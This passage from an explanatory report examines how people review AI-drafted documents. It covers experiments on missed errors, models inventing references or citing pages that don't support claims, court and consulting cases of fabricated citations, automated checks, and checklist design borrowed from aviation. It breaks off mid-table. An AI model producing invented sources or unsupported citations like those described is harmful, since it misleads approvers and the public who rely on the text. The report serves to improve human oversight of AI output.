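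The third change required some participants to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more errors, the result the paper's abstract emphasizes, but they also raised fewer false alarms. They judged 68 percent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 percent for the others, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

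The requirement therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object, rather than worse at telling correct figures from false ones. Some may have let a doubtful figure pass to avoid the typing, and others may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI's figure was right. An approver could still be worse off with such a rule, because a false figure in a published policy usually does more harm than a needless query.

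Beck and colleagues recommend that one group flag errors and another correct them, though they didn't test this. Splitting the tasks would remove the extra work that discourages flagging, but it might also bring back the false alarms.

The kind of error mattered much more than the design of the task:

| Figure shown to participants | Judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or type of emissions | about 77% |
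| Number that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |
| Correct number that takes specialist knowledge to recognise | 21% |

Participants were fairly good at comparing a number with a table, though they missed about one in five of the simplest errors. They were poor at deciding whether the number measured the right thing. In the last row, 79 percent rejected a correct figure because they didn't understand two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Experts would probably do better on the last two rows. But an approver who isn't an expert may, like the participants, be able to confirm that a figure appears in the source but not that it means what the draft claims.

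Overall accuracy was about 67 percent, only modestly better than the 57 percent someone would have scored by marking every figure as wrong.

Some participants had completed a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them judged the figures more accurately, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring attitudes when choosing reviewers, but their test favoured sceptics because most of the scored figures were wrong. Suppose a sceptic finds 75 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 30 percent of correct figures, while a more trusting reviewer finds 60 percent and wrongly rejects 20 percent.

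| Figures judged correctly, on average | Sceptic | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 figures, 4 of them wrong | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 figures, 4 of them wrong | 70 | 79 |

The sceptic finds more errors than the trusting reviewer in both cases, but in the second case also sends someone to investigate 29 correct figures, compared with the trusting reviewer's 19.

### Whether the AI label matters

Neither experiment shows whether people would have caught more errors if they had believed a person wrote the material. Two later trials tested this by showing everyone the same errors and changing only the stated author.

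In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review the mark on one student's exercise. The mark was always 5 out of 10, and the researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw a student with four right answers, who deserved an 8, and the others saw a student with one right answer, who deserved a 2. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

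| Average distance from the correct mark, in points | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Original mark too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Original mark too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label widened the gap by 22 percent when the mark was too harsh. That figure is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics and corresponds to a difference of 0.30 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

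For generous marks, the difference between the AI and colleague labels was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from 0.63 points better with the AI label to 0.41 points worse, so teachers may still treat generous marks from an AI differently from a colleague's.

In both columns, teachers left much of the error uncorrected. The original mark was three points off and the screen showed which answers were right, but teachers who thought a colleague had set the mark still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the correct one. Most of the remaining error therefore had nothing to do with AI. Teachers may have been unwilling to change a mark by that much, or may have thought the work deserved something other than two points per right answer.

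The researchers attribute the AI effect to teachers taking strictness as a sign of competence. This explanation fits poorly with the ratings, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average even when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after setting their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimated effects were larger in those groups, but the paper itself advises caution because some confidence intervals overlap.

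The second trial involved managers in human resources and finance. Under its registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), each manager would review up to five documents containing planted errors. The researchers would tell one group that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from "ALEX-3, an AI employee" under their supervision, and a third that they came from a human employee. The State of Brand gives two examples of the errors: a budget claimed that a contract would cut costs although the attached spreadsheet showed them rising, and an advertisement for an entry-level job required more than ten years of experience.

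Accounts of the results conflict. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm that helped run the trial, reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the research paper that followed in July, reports that the label hardly mattered for most managers. The label reduced error detection by about 16 percent among the roughly 23 percent whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* also reports the 16 percent reduction for these organisations, and specifies that it is relative to the "AI tool" label.

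The two versions can't both be true of managers in general. If detection fell by 16 percent in 23 percent of cases and stayed the same in the rest, the overall fall would be about 4 percent. The narrower finding is safer to use but still uncertain, because in a trial of about 1,200 managers the affected group would have had only about 90 people per label. Organisations that put AI on their charts also differ from others in many ways, so something other than the chart may make their managers vulnerable to the label.

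BCG also reports that when the AI was called an employee, managers assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. An organisation can avoid that risk by calling the software a tool and naming the person who is responsible for the draft.

### How people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey about what people do when no one asks them to check, whereas experiments measure what they do when a researcher asks. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025.

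Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but only 13 percent said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, such as websites or a search engine, and others may do this without mentioning it. Nobody compared these answers with behaviour, and people may claim to check more than they do. Surgical staff, for example, recorded far more checks than video showed.

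About 11 percent of respondents said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this works for absurd mistakes but not for plausible ones. For example, the reply about the child's stomach bug would have looked suspicious only to someone who compared it carefully with the symptoms in the message. Other respondents trusted the AI more after using it for a while, or felt that checking defeated the purpose of using it to save time.

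Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes, which most of them already knew. They preferred instructions to verify the results, and some wanted to know exactly how. This preference is weak evidence that a checklist would help, because doctors liked the SLOW checklist and it showed no sign of improving diagnoses.

### Protocols and explanations

None of these experiments compared reviewers who had a checklist with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show whether a checklist helps people find errors in AI text. The Greek teachers all had a list of right and wrong answers, which Goulas and colleagues call a checklist. They still left much of the error in place, but they might have left more without the list.

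An editing program that Laban and colleagues presented in 2024 comes closest to a set protocol. Kelley and colleagues call its approach "warn-verify-audit" and group it with other interfaces that warn users or show the model's reasoning. They write that such designs have often improved measures such as error detection, speed or users' opinions. But a reviewer who works faster and likes the program better may still miss the same errors. These programs also change what the reviewer sees, while a paper checklist leaves the reviewer to find the evidence.

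Showing the reasons behind an AI's answer seems an obvious way to help a reviewer, but it can backfire. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the net effect is a gain:

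0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6 ≈ 3.4 points

A hospital that wants more correct diagnoses overall should therefore show the AI's explanations. But explanations hinder an approver whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because a persuasive reason makes a wrong answer harder to reject.

People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, largely because they overrated their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, but it means people check the AI's confident mistakes least carefully.

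### Old models, low stakes and frequent errors

The doctors' simulation appeared in 2025, so its drafts came from a model that is now at least a year old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes such as a wrong medication name. The result is still relevant, because a doctor who overlooks an error from an old model would probably overlook the same error from a new one. The experiments with emissions figures and student marks depend even less on the model, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. All of these results depend on how closely the errors resemble those in current drafts, and newer systems may make a different mix of mistakes.

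Participants also had little to lose. The people checking emissions figures earned £1.95, and the Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity. No missed error harmed a real patient or student. An approver whose signature will appear in a government gazette has more reason to be careful, although the draft policy that South Africa's minister signed still contained the invented references.

The frequency of errors probably biases the results in the other direction. Errors appeared in 22 percent of the doctors' drafts, 57 percent of the scored emissions figures and every mark the teachers saw. Approvers usually see far fewer errors, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. None of these experiments varied both the stakes and the error rate, so it is unclear whether real approvers do better or worse than these participants.

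Participants also checked only a brief reply, one figure or one mark, often with the evidence beside it. Someone approving a 60-page draft has to decide which claims to check and then open the sources. Participants in the first three experiments did not have to do either.

In Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems become more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. As an invented example, suppose that checking a draft takes effort worth £20 to the reviewer and always reveals an error if there is one. If one draft in ten contains an error, a reward of £200 per error found just covers the effort. If one in 1,000 does, the reward has to be £20,000. Paying for each check instead of each error would avoid such large rewards, but the organisation would then need a way to confirm that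 the reviewer really checked.

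## Errors in AI text that checklists for human drafts miss

Checking every claim in a draft can take hours, so ordinary review forms mostly cover things an approver can see without opening a source, such as whether every section is complete, the prose is clear and sources are cited. These features don't make a claim true, but they are useful to check because a person who writes a tidy draft has usually taken care with the facts as well. For example, someone who lists 60 references in full has normally had to find 60 documents.

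A language model can produce a full reference or a polished paragraph just as easily when the content is false. An invented example shows what the approver loses. Suppose that 80 percent of drafts are accurate. When people write them, 90 percent of the accurate drafts and 30 percent of the inaccurate ones have complete references. When a model writes them, 98 percent of both do. Once the approver has seen that the references are complete, the probability that the draft is accurate is:

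Human draft: (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 92 percent

AI draft: (0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 80 percent

The approver has learned something about the human draft and nothing about the AI draft.

In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), an appellate lawyer in California, argues that reading more carefully doesn't help much. Lawyers who did their own research know roughly where each statement came from, so they proofread mainly for slips. When a model wrote the text, they lack this knowledge, and their expertise makes plausible legal language easier to accept. Ehrlich once almost missed an invented quotation because the brief had already cited the same case correctly twice. This is one lawyer's experience, not an experiment, but it is consistent with pilots seeing the switch position they expect instead of the actual one.

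A signature can mislead reviewers about who made a document. Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not made them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies when they compared it with the AI-generated version.

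### Invented sources

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes a dispute over visits to a family dog in which one side's lawyer cited two court cases that don't exist. The opposing lawyer didn't notice and submitted a proposed order that cited both cases, which the court approved. When the opposing lawyer later objected, the first lawyer insisted that the cases were real and supplied more publication details, including a decision date. Those details would have made the citations more convincing to anyone judging them by completeness.

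*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among ten models, the share of references that were invented ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Web access reduces the number of invented references in AI text but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, mostly from 2025, and found that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses they cited had probably never existed. The worst was a Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent, which cited 113 addresses per question, about 15 of them apparently invented. The paper calls its figures lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because it counted a dead address as invented if the Internet Archive had no copy, and the archive may never have saved some real pages.

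Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of 2025 and 2026 models from the same developers, without internet access. The newer models cited much more, and in all four pairs they invented more references per answer, even where the share of references that were invented didn't rise. The researchers suspect that training with search tools teaches models to cite habitually, even when they can't search. In programming, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the software packages they named didn't exist. The best of the five did no better than the best model in a 2024 test.

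Many invented references get past expert authors and reviewers. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Not all of these references came from AI. Topaz began the audit after a journal queried a reference that an AI tool had inserted into his own paper while he was using it to polish the text.

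Looking up the author isn't enough to expose fake references. According to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, the consulting firm Deloitte cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a health report for a Canadian province.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

An approver who only confirms that every source exists will miss claims that the sources don't support. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal considered sanctions for a lawyer who had used AI-generated citations without verifying them. Some of the citations were invented, and others cited existing cases inaccurately.

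Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Cited but Not Verified*. They asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links. They then tested whether each link opened, and used an AI judge to decide whether the page was on the right topic and supported the stated facts. The table shows five of the models.

| | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
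|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column probably overstates the errors. The judge counted uncertain facts as unsupported, and the researchers applied each link to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. Even so, the gap between the columns is so large that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the claim beside it.

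Onweller and colleagues tested two models further and found that more research made this problem worse. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92 percent of the links still opened and led to relevant pages. An approver could easily mistake the longer research for greater care.

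### Altered figures, omissions and overconfident conclusions

When AI copies a figure from a table into a draft, it can change the figure's value or meaning. Rossignol and Luo give an example in *Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client*, where the source reports 12 percent growth in revenue and the AI text reports it as growth in profit. A reviewer who only checks that "12%" appears in the source will miss this error.

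In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write three medical papers from public data, then tried to trace 136 numerical claims back to the tables of results. They found 74 exact matches, 48 rounded or derived figures and 14 figures (10 percent) that they couldn't trace. An untraced figure may be right and a matching one may describe the wrong thing, so the 10 percent isn't an error rate.

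The same papers show how much a fluent draft can leave out. By the researchers' own assessment, the final versions met 61 to 83 percent of the applicable items in the relevant reporting guidelines. One draft lacked a registration statement, which was added after a check. The trials in peer review showed that human authors leave similar gaps, but research with AI can add another cause of omissions. Ehrlich warns that a lawyer who asks a model for a case supporting an argument may stop there and never come across the cases against it.

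One of the three papers also drew a conclusion that its data couldn't support. It used a survey that examined 5,010 adults once, and found that obesity and diabetes tended to occur together. Its conclusion used prognostic language, but data from a single point in time can't show who will become ill later. Nam and colleagues had the conclusion reworded after a software check flagged it. Their supplement suggests that the first draft was sound and that the problem entered in a later version. One case in three papers is too little to estimate how often models make this error.

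### Items that would expose the errors

The table sets typical form items beside ones that would expose each error if the reviewer carried them out properly.

| Error | Typical item | Item that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Are sources cited? | Search for the exact title outside the draft. Does the document exist, with this author and date? |
| Real source, unsupported claim | Are the sources relevant and reputable? | Open the source. Which sentence supports the claim? |
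| Altered figure | Are the figures clearly presented? | Find the figure in the source. Does it refer to the same measure, year and unit? |
| Omission | Is every section complete? | Search for contrary evidence without using the draft. Does the draft deal with it? |
| Overconfident conclusion | Is the conclusion clear? | What did the study measure, and could that show what the draft concludes? |

A reviewer can answer every item in the middle column by reading the draft. Those in the right column take much longer, and the last three may also need a specialist. For example, people in the emissions figures experiment often couldn't tell whether a number measured the right thing.

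Florida's courts now use the more specific kind of item. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing is stating that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers every filing, whether or not AI helped write it. Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains that it replaced differing local rules.

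One earlier local certificate covered more than the new statement. The Florida Bar's *11th and 17th circuits order disclosure, certification of AI use* quotes its wording, in which signers declared that they had independently verified every citation and all AI-drafted language, including facts and legal analysis. The new statement is easier to disprove. Neither mentions authorities that the filing leaves out.

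A checklist item can also specify how to search. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs human checkers to look for a sentence's citations beside it, in the surrounding text, and at the end of the report. They are then told to search the source material for paraphrases of the sentence's key terms, because the writer may have reworded the original. But the source material in that study was plans and notes by other AI agents, so a match didn't prove that the original source supported the sentence.

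### Reviews that failed

Even the right checklist item doesn't help if the reviewer checks one version of a document and the organisation uses another. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), decided by Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer said he normally had AI software research and write a first draft, then verified every citation himself. He told the court that he had done this, but had made his final edits in the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft.

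That draft stated that the court had "repeatedly entertained, and granted" appeals like his, and cited an invented decision by the same court. In fact, the court had no jurisdiction over such appeals. It rejected his explanation as an excuse and referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

The lawyer also gave the court the corrected version he said he had intended to file. It left out law, settled since at least 1979, that defeated his argument. If his account is true, he removed the false citations without noticing this omission, and checking the citations in the draft would not have revealed it. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the right draft, but that would only prevent him from filing the wrong version. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version, so that any later change is visible.

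In another case, a California law office's written rules required a person to verify all AI output against primary sources. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports that a lawyer there added invented quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had. The court held that his plan would have been inadequate even without the misunderstanding, because he never intended a lawyer to read the cases.

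The consulting firm KPMG also had rules requiring human oversight when it published a report on AI agents in October 2025. It withdrew the report in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, an AI-detection company, found that only five of the report's 45 citations correctly pointed to the cited source. It judged the others misleading, partly fabricated or too vague to verify, according to The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. The report also stated that 55 percent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, but the figure in KPMG's own survey from the same month was 71 percent.

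GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding AI errors, but the objections from UBS and the others don't depend on its count. KPMG said it expected staff to validate content and verify independent sources, and that it was reviewing what had happened. Its statement doesn't show whether someone reviewed the report badly or nobody reviewed it. iAfrica quotes South Africa's minister promising consequences for those responsible for "drafting and quality assurance" of his department's draft policy, so the department had evidently given someone the job of checking it.

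### Automated checks

Software can do some of this work with fixed rules, which give the same answer every time. Rao and colleagues wrote a program that tests whether a web address works and, if it doesn't, whether the Internet Archive has a copy. When three models used it to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 5–16 percent to under 1 percent by the researchers' main count, though the paper also gives a figure of 1.8 percent for invented addresses from one of the models. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because websites blocked it.

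A link check doesn't show whether a page supports a claim. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, all of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a link check would have passed them all, but more than half of the facts failed the AI judge's check. Software that compares quotations with court opinions is also limited. Ehrlich finds one such tool useful, but it examines only words inside quotation marks.

Nam and colleagues tested a broader set of fixed checks in June 2026, such as whether the number of patients excluded from a study adds up and whether the numbers in the text match the tables. They planted 27 defects, one at a time, and ran the relevant check on each. They also gave the defects to a general AI reviewer and told it to list every problem it could find.

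| Type of defect | Planted | Found by fixed checks | Found by AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and missing analyses | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusion beyond the study design | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use of reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and computer code | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The perfect score shows that the checks work as designed, but not how many errors they would miss in an ordinary draft. The researchers built the checks, chose the defects and ran the test, and Nam founded the company that develops the software. They disclose this and describe the test as a challenge on known types of failure, not a sample of real errors.

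The comparison also favours the fixed checks. Fourteen of the 27 defects involved style or code, and some were in files that a reviewer of the text couldn't see. The AI reviewer found 9 of the other 13. It had one attempt with one prompt, and the researchers don't report its false alarms. The test also left out the two defects most relevant to invented sources, a fabricated article identifier and a wrong list of authors, because checking them required an internet connection.

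The fixed checks raised no false alarms on clean versions of the test documents, where the researchers counted only the signal each check was meant to detect. The checks raised a few false alarms in other use. One flagged the researchers' own article for prognostic claims that the article discussed only to explain the check's purpose.

Fixed checks can't show whether a paper discloses its real weaknesses or its overall argument is sound. For instance, the check on conclusions flags prognostic wording in a study of a single point in time, but a conclusion can overstate the findings in many other ways. Nam and colleagues stress that a clean result means only that a particular mechanical failure didn't occur. They haven't yet tested whether the checks help human reviewers catch more errors.

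Questions of meaning therefore need a person or another model, and models vary in how well they answer them. Models can be unreliable even at checking whether a reference exists. *GhostCite* (2026) tested models on 100 references, half of them valid. GPT-5 classified only 36 correctly, which is worse than guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, got 56 right but failed to recognise 44 of the 50 valid references. Looking up the reference in a library database is a better check.

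A model can check a text more easily when it is given the source. Rossignol and Luo describe a tool at the consulting firm McKinsey that works this way. They report that everything it flagged was a real error and that it missed none, but they also report an F1 score of 81.3 percent, which combines these two measures. The three results can't all come from the same test, because a tool with no false alarms and no misses would have an F1 score of 100 percent. If the F1 score is right and there were no false alarms, the tool missed about 31 percent of the errors.

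## Which design choices make a checklist work

Researchers usually compare a checklist with no checklist and seldom compare two versions of the same list, so it is easier to learn whether a checklist helped than which of its features mattered. The best evidence about a feature comes from trials that randomly assign people to work with or without it. Comparisons across studies are weaker because the lists, users and tasks all differ. For several features, there is only expert advice.

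The table gives the most direct evidence for nine design choices. Earlier sections covered all of these studies except *Active Design Reviews* (1985), in which Parnas and Weiss describe how they reviewed the design of flight software for a US Navy aircraft.

| Design choice | Study | Kind of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific or general item | Porter and colleagues | Randomised contrast | Specific questions found more faults, but later experiments disagree |
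| Observable feature or state of mind | Sibbald and colleagues | Randomised contrast | Neither list significantly reduced errors |
| Tailored or generic | Boritz and Timoshenko | Comparison across studies | Tailored lists look more promising |
| Length | Degani and Wiener | Expert advice | Split long lists |
| Timing | Struthers and colleagues | Randomised contrast | Putting the items into writing templates brought no reliable gain |
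| Who performs it | Cobo and colleagues (2007) | Randomised contrast | Adding a statistician helped; suggesting a guideline to ordinary reviewers had no clear effect |
| Whether one can answer without looking | Parnas and Weiss | Expert advice | Ask for the evidence, not for a yes |
| Whether a failed item stops the process | Ramirez and colleagues | Expert advice | Journals should insist, since authors dealt with only about 55% of the queried items |
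| Whether anyone tests the result | Becker and colleagues | Comparison across airports | Airports that plant test images detect more threats |

None of the four randomised comparisons is conclusive. The clearest success came from the statistician, who also brought knowledge that a checklist can't supply. Checklist designers today therefore have to rely mostly on plausible reasoning.

### Questions that force a look

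Parnas and Weiss complained that reviewers of software designs typically received a mass of documents, read little of it and avoided embarrassment by saying nothing. They instead gave reviewers a questionnaire that could be completed only by studying the design. For each function, the reviewer had to answer "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" They didn't ask whether such an assumption existed because they thought this would make it "too easy to say 'yes'".

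They write that they found many more errors this way than a conventional review would have. However, they didn't run a conventional review of the same design, so the comparison rests on their judgment from experience.

The same change works for a memo, where "Has this claim been verified?" becomes "Which sentence in the source supports this claim?" A careless approver could still make up an answer, but a colleague could catch it in a minute.

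A precise answer to a checklist item doesn't prove that anyone checked it. Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988 because the crew hadn't extended the flaps. *Cockpit Checklists*, a 1993 paper by Degani and Wiener, reports that on the cockpit recording investigators heard the second officer call "flaps" and the first officer give the correct answer, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", in less than a second. That was too fast for him to have checked two readings and a light. Pilots can recite such answers because they are the same from flight to flight. An approver is less able to answer by rote, because each claim needs a different supporting sentence.

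It also matters which answer takes more work. In the experiment with emissions figures, having to type the correct value discouraged objections. A form that requires evidence only when a reviewer objects may do the same. A better form would require evidence when the reviewer accepts a claim. Nobody has tested this, and it might cause more false alarms.

Automating a checklist can also lead people to check less. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve airline crews fly a simulator with one of three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one that required pilots to acknowledge each item, and one that marked completed items automatically. They report evidence of a possible drawback to the fully automatic version. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) conclude that crews gather less information when they can rely on the checklist's display of a system's state instead of checking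 the system itself. Twelve crews is a small sample for comparing three designs, but an approver who sees a green tick from citation-checking software is in a similar position and may not open the source.

Questions about a state of mind, such as "Was my judgment affected by any cognitive bias?", are also weak because nobody else can check the answer. By contrast, when someone repeats a message aloud, the other person can hear a mistake. Japanese railway researchers Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2019) report in a conference abstract, *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*, that such spoken confirmation halved communication errors in an experiment.

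### Specific, short and tailored lists

A general checklist may add little to ordinary careful reading. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 35 percent of a program's defects with a checklist and 43 percent when reading as they liked. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and false alarms were slightly more common with the checklist. Porter and colleagues also found that a general checklist did no better than free reading.

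Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people to review the design as a whole, in case the specific questions had left out something important.

*Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a guide for programmers, warns that teams commonly add items to a checklist and never remove any, until the list is too long to use. The guide recommends that a checklist be short and that it cover all known pitfalls. It is hard to do both, and the guide suggests splitting the list into several with a smaller scope.

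Degani and Wiener found that some older aircraft had up to 76 items on the checklist used before engine start, and many pilots complained of skipping items on long lists. Crews also tended to set the switches while reading a long list, which saved time but meant the list no longer served as a second check. These observations are a good reason to avoid very long lists, but they don't show that short lists work. The ten-item reminder to journal reviewers and the 38-part guideline for animal research both did little to improve papers.

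In *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, Wiener (1993) says that anyone who proposes a new safety measure should name a well-defined problem it would reduce, and that "good for safety" isn't enough. For a checklist, this means deleting any item if nobody can name the error it should catch.

Tailoring a checklist takes time, and a drafter who does it could steer the reviewer away from weak points. Tailoring may also be less necessary for reviewing AI drafts than for detecting fraud. Frauds differ from company to company, but invented sources and altered figures can appear in a memo on any subject, so the same specific questions will work for every memo.

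### Timing and stopping

Some evidence supports using a checklist while the work is under way. *Less is More* (2022), a paper on finding security flaws in code, cites a study of HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report such flaws. Outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new flaw if the developers hadn't followed a security checklist while writing the program. This is a correlation, and developers who follow checklists are probably more careful in other ways.

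An approver's check has to come after the last edit, or it may cover a different version from the one that goes out. It also has to come early enough that the approver can realistically reject the draft. Degani and Wiener describe the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. An operations manager had told staff in a memo to pressure the first officer if he wasn't moving fast enough, because sailing late "isn't on". An approver who receives a draft an hour before the minister needs it is under similar pressure.

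Some electronic cockpit checklists use sensors to keep an item open until the control is in the right position. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, reviewed two decades of airline accidents and argued that electronic lists reduce or eliminate several types of error, such as skipping an item. Boorman worked for Boeing, which makes aircraft with such lists, and a study of past accidents can only estimate what a crew would have done with different equipment. A paper form can't stop anyone from proceeding, so the organisation needs a rule for what to do when an item fails.

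### Degani and Wiener's guidelines

Degani and Wiener searched for research on how to design a checklist and found none, so they wrote their own guidelines. The 1990 report for NASA has 16. The 1993 paper leaves out five, on matters such as airline mergers and government inspectors. The remaining 11, in shortened form, are:

1. Answer with the actual setting, such as "altimeters, 30.10", not with "checked" or "set".
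2. Touch or point to each control while checking it.
3. Divide a long checklist into shorter ones.
4. Follow the layout of the cockpit in a logical order.
5. Time items that depend on other people, such as fuellers, to match their work.
6. Put the most critical items as near the start as possible, even if this conflicts with guidelines 4 and 5.
7. Repeat critical items, such as the flaps, that may need resetting.
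8. Make the announcement that the checklist is complete its last item.
9. Finish critical checklists early, well before take-off.
10. Leave enough slack for the crew to catch up or correct a mistake.
11. Warn crews that pressure to leave on time leads to careless checks.

The guidelines rest on 72 flights with 42 crews, interviews with 15 pilots, and reports of accidents and incidents. Degani and Wiener didn't intend the study to provide statistical estimates. Its strength is showing how a badly designed list can cause a mistake. In one incident behind guideline 5, a crew at Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, postponed it and forgot it. They noticed about ten minutes after take-off and had to return. According to the pilot's report, about three quarters of the airline's departures from Denver didn't have the fuel on board by the end of that checklist.

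Only guideline 2 has clear experimental support, and that support comes from outside aviation. Japanese railway workers have long pointed at what they are checking and named it aloud. EMBS, an engineering society, describes a 1994 experiment in which workers made 2.38 errors per 100 actions on a simple task when they took no precautions, and fewer when they pointed or called. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) also tested the technique in a laboratory. A busy cockpit is very different from a simple task on the ground, so the benefit may not be the same size there.

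There seem to be no controlled tests of the other ten. Later guidance has a similar basis. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, drew its advice about electronic checklists from general human-factors principles, a literature review and observations of flights.

The Madrid crash supports guideline 6, because the flaps were the last item on a checklist that the crew never finished. It also shows the limits of guidelines 1 and 7, because neither an exact answer nor several chances to check the flaps prevented the crash. Degani and Wiener themselves warn that too much repetition can make each check seem less important.

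### A 30-minute protocol

Suppose an approver has 30 minutes to review an AI-drafted policy memo with 40 checkable claims. The protocol below follows the better-supported design choices, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The drafter first numbers the claims and gives the exact source passage that supports each one. Without this, ten source checks won't fit into 20 minutes. At *BMJ Open*, the specialist who compared manuscripts with their checklists needed about 11 minutes per item.

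| Minutes | What the approver does | Return the draft if |
|---|---|---|
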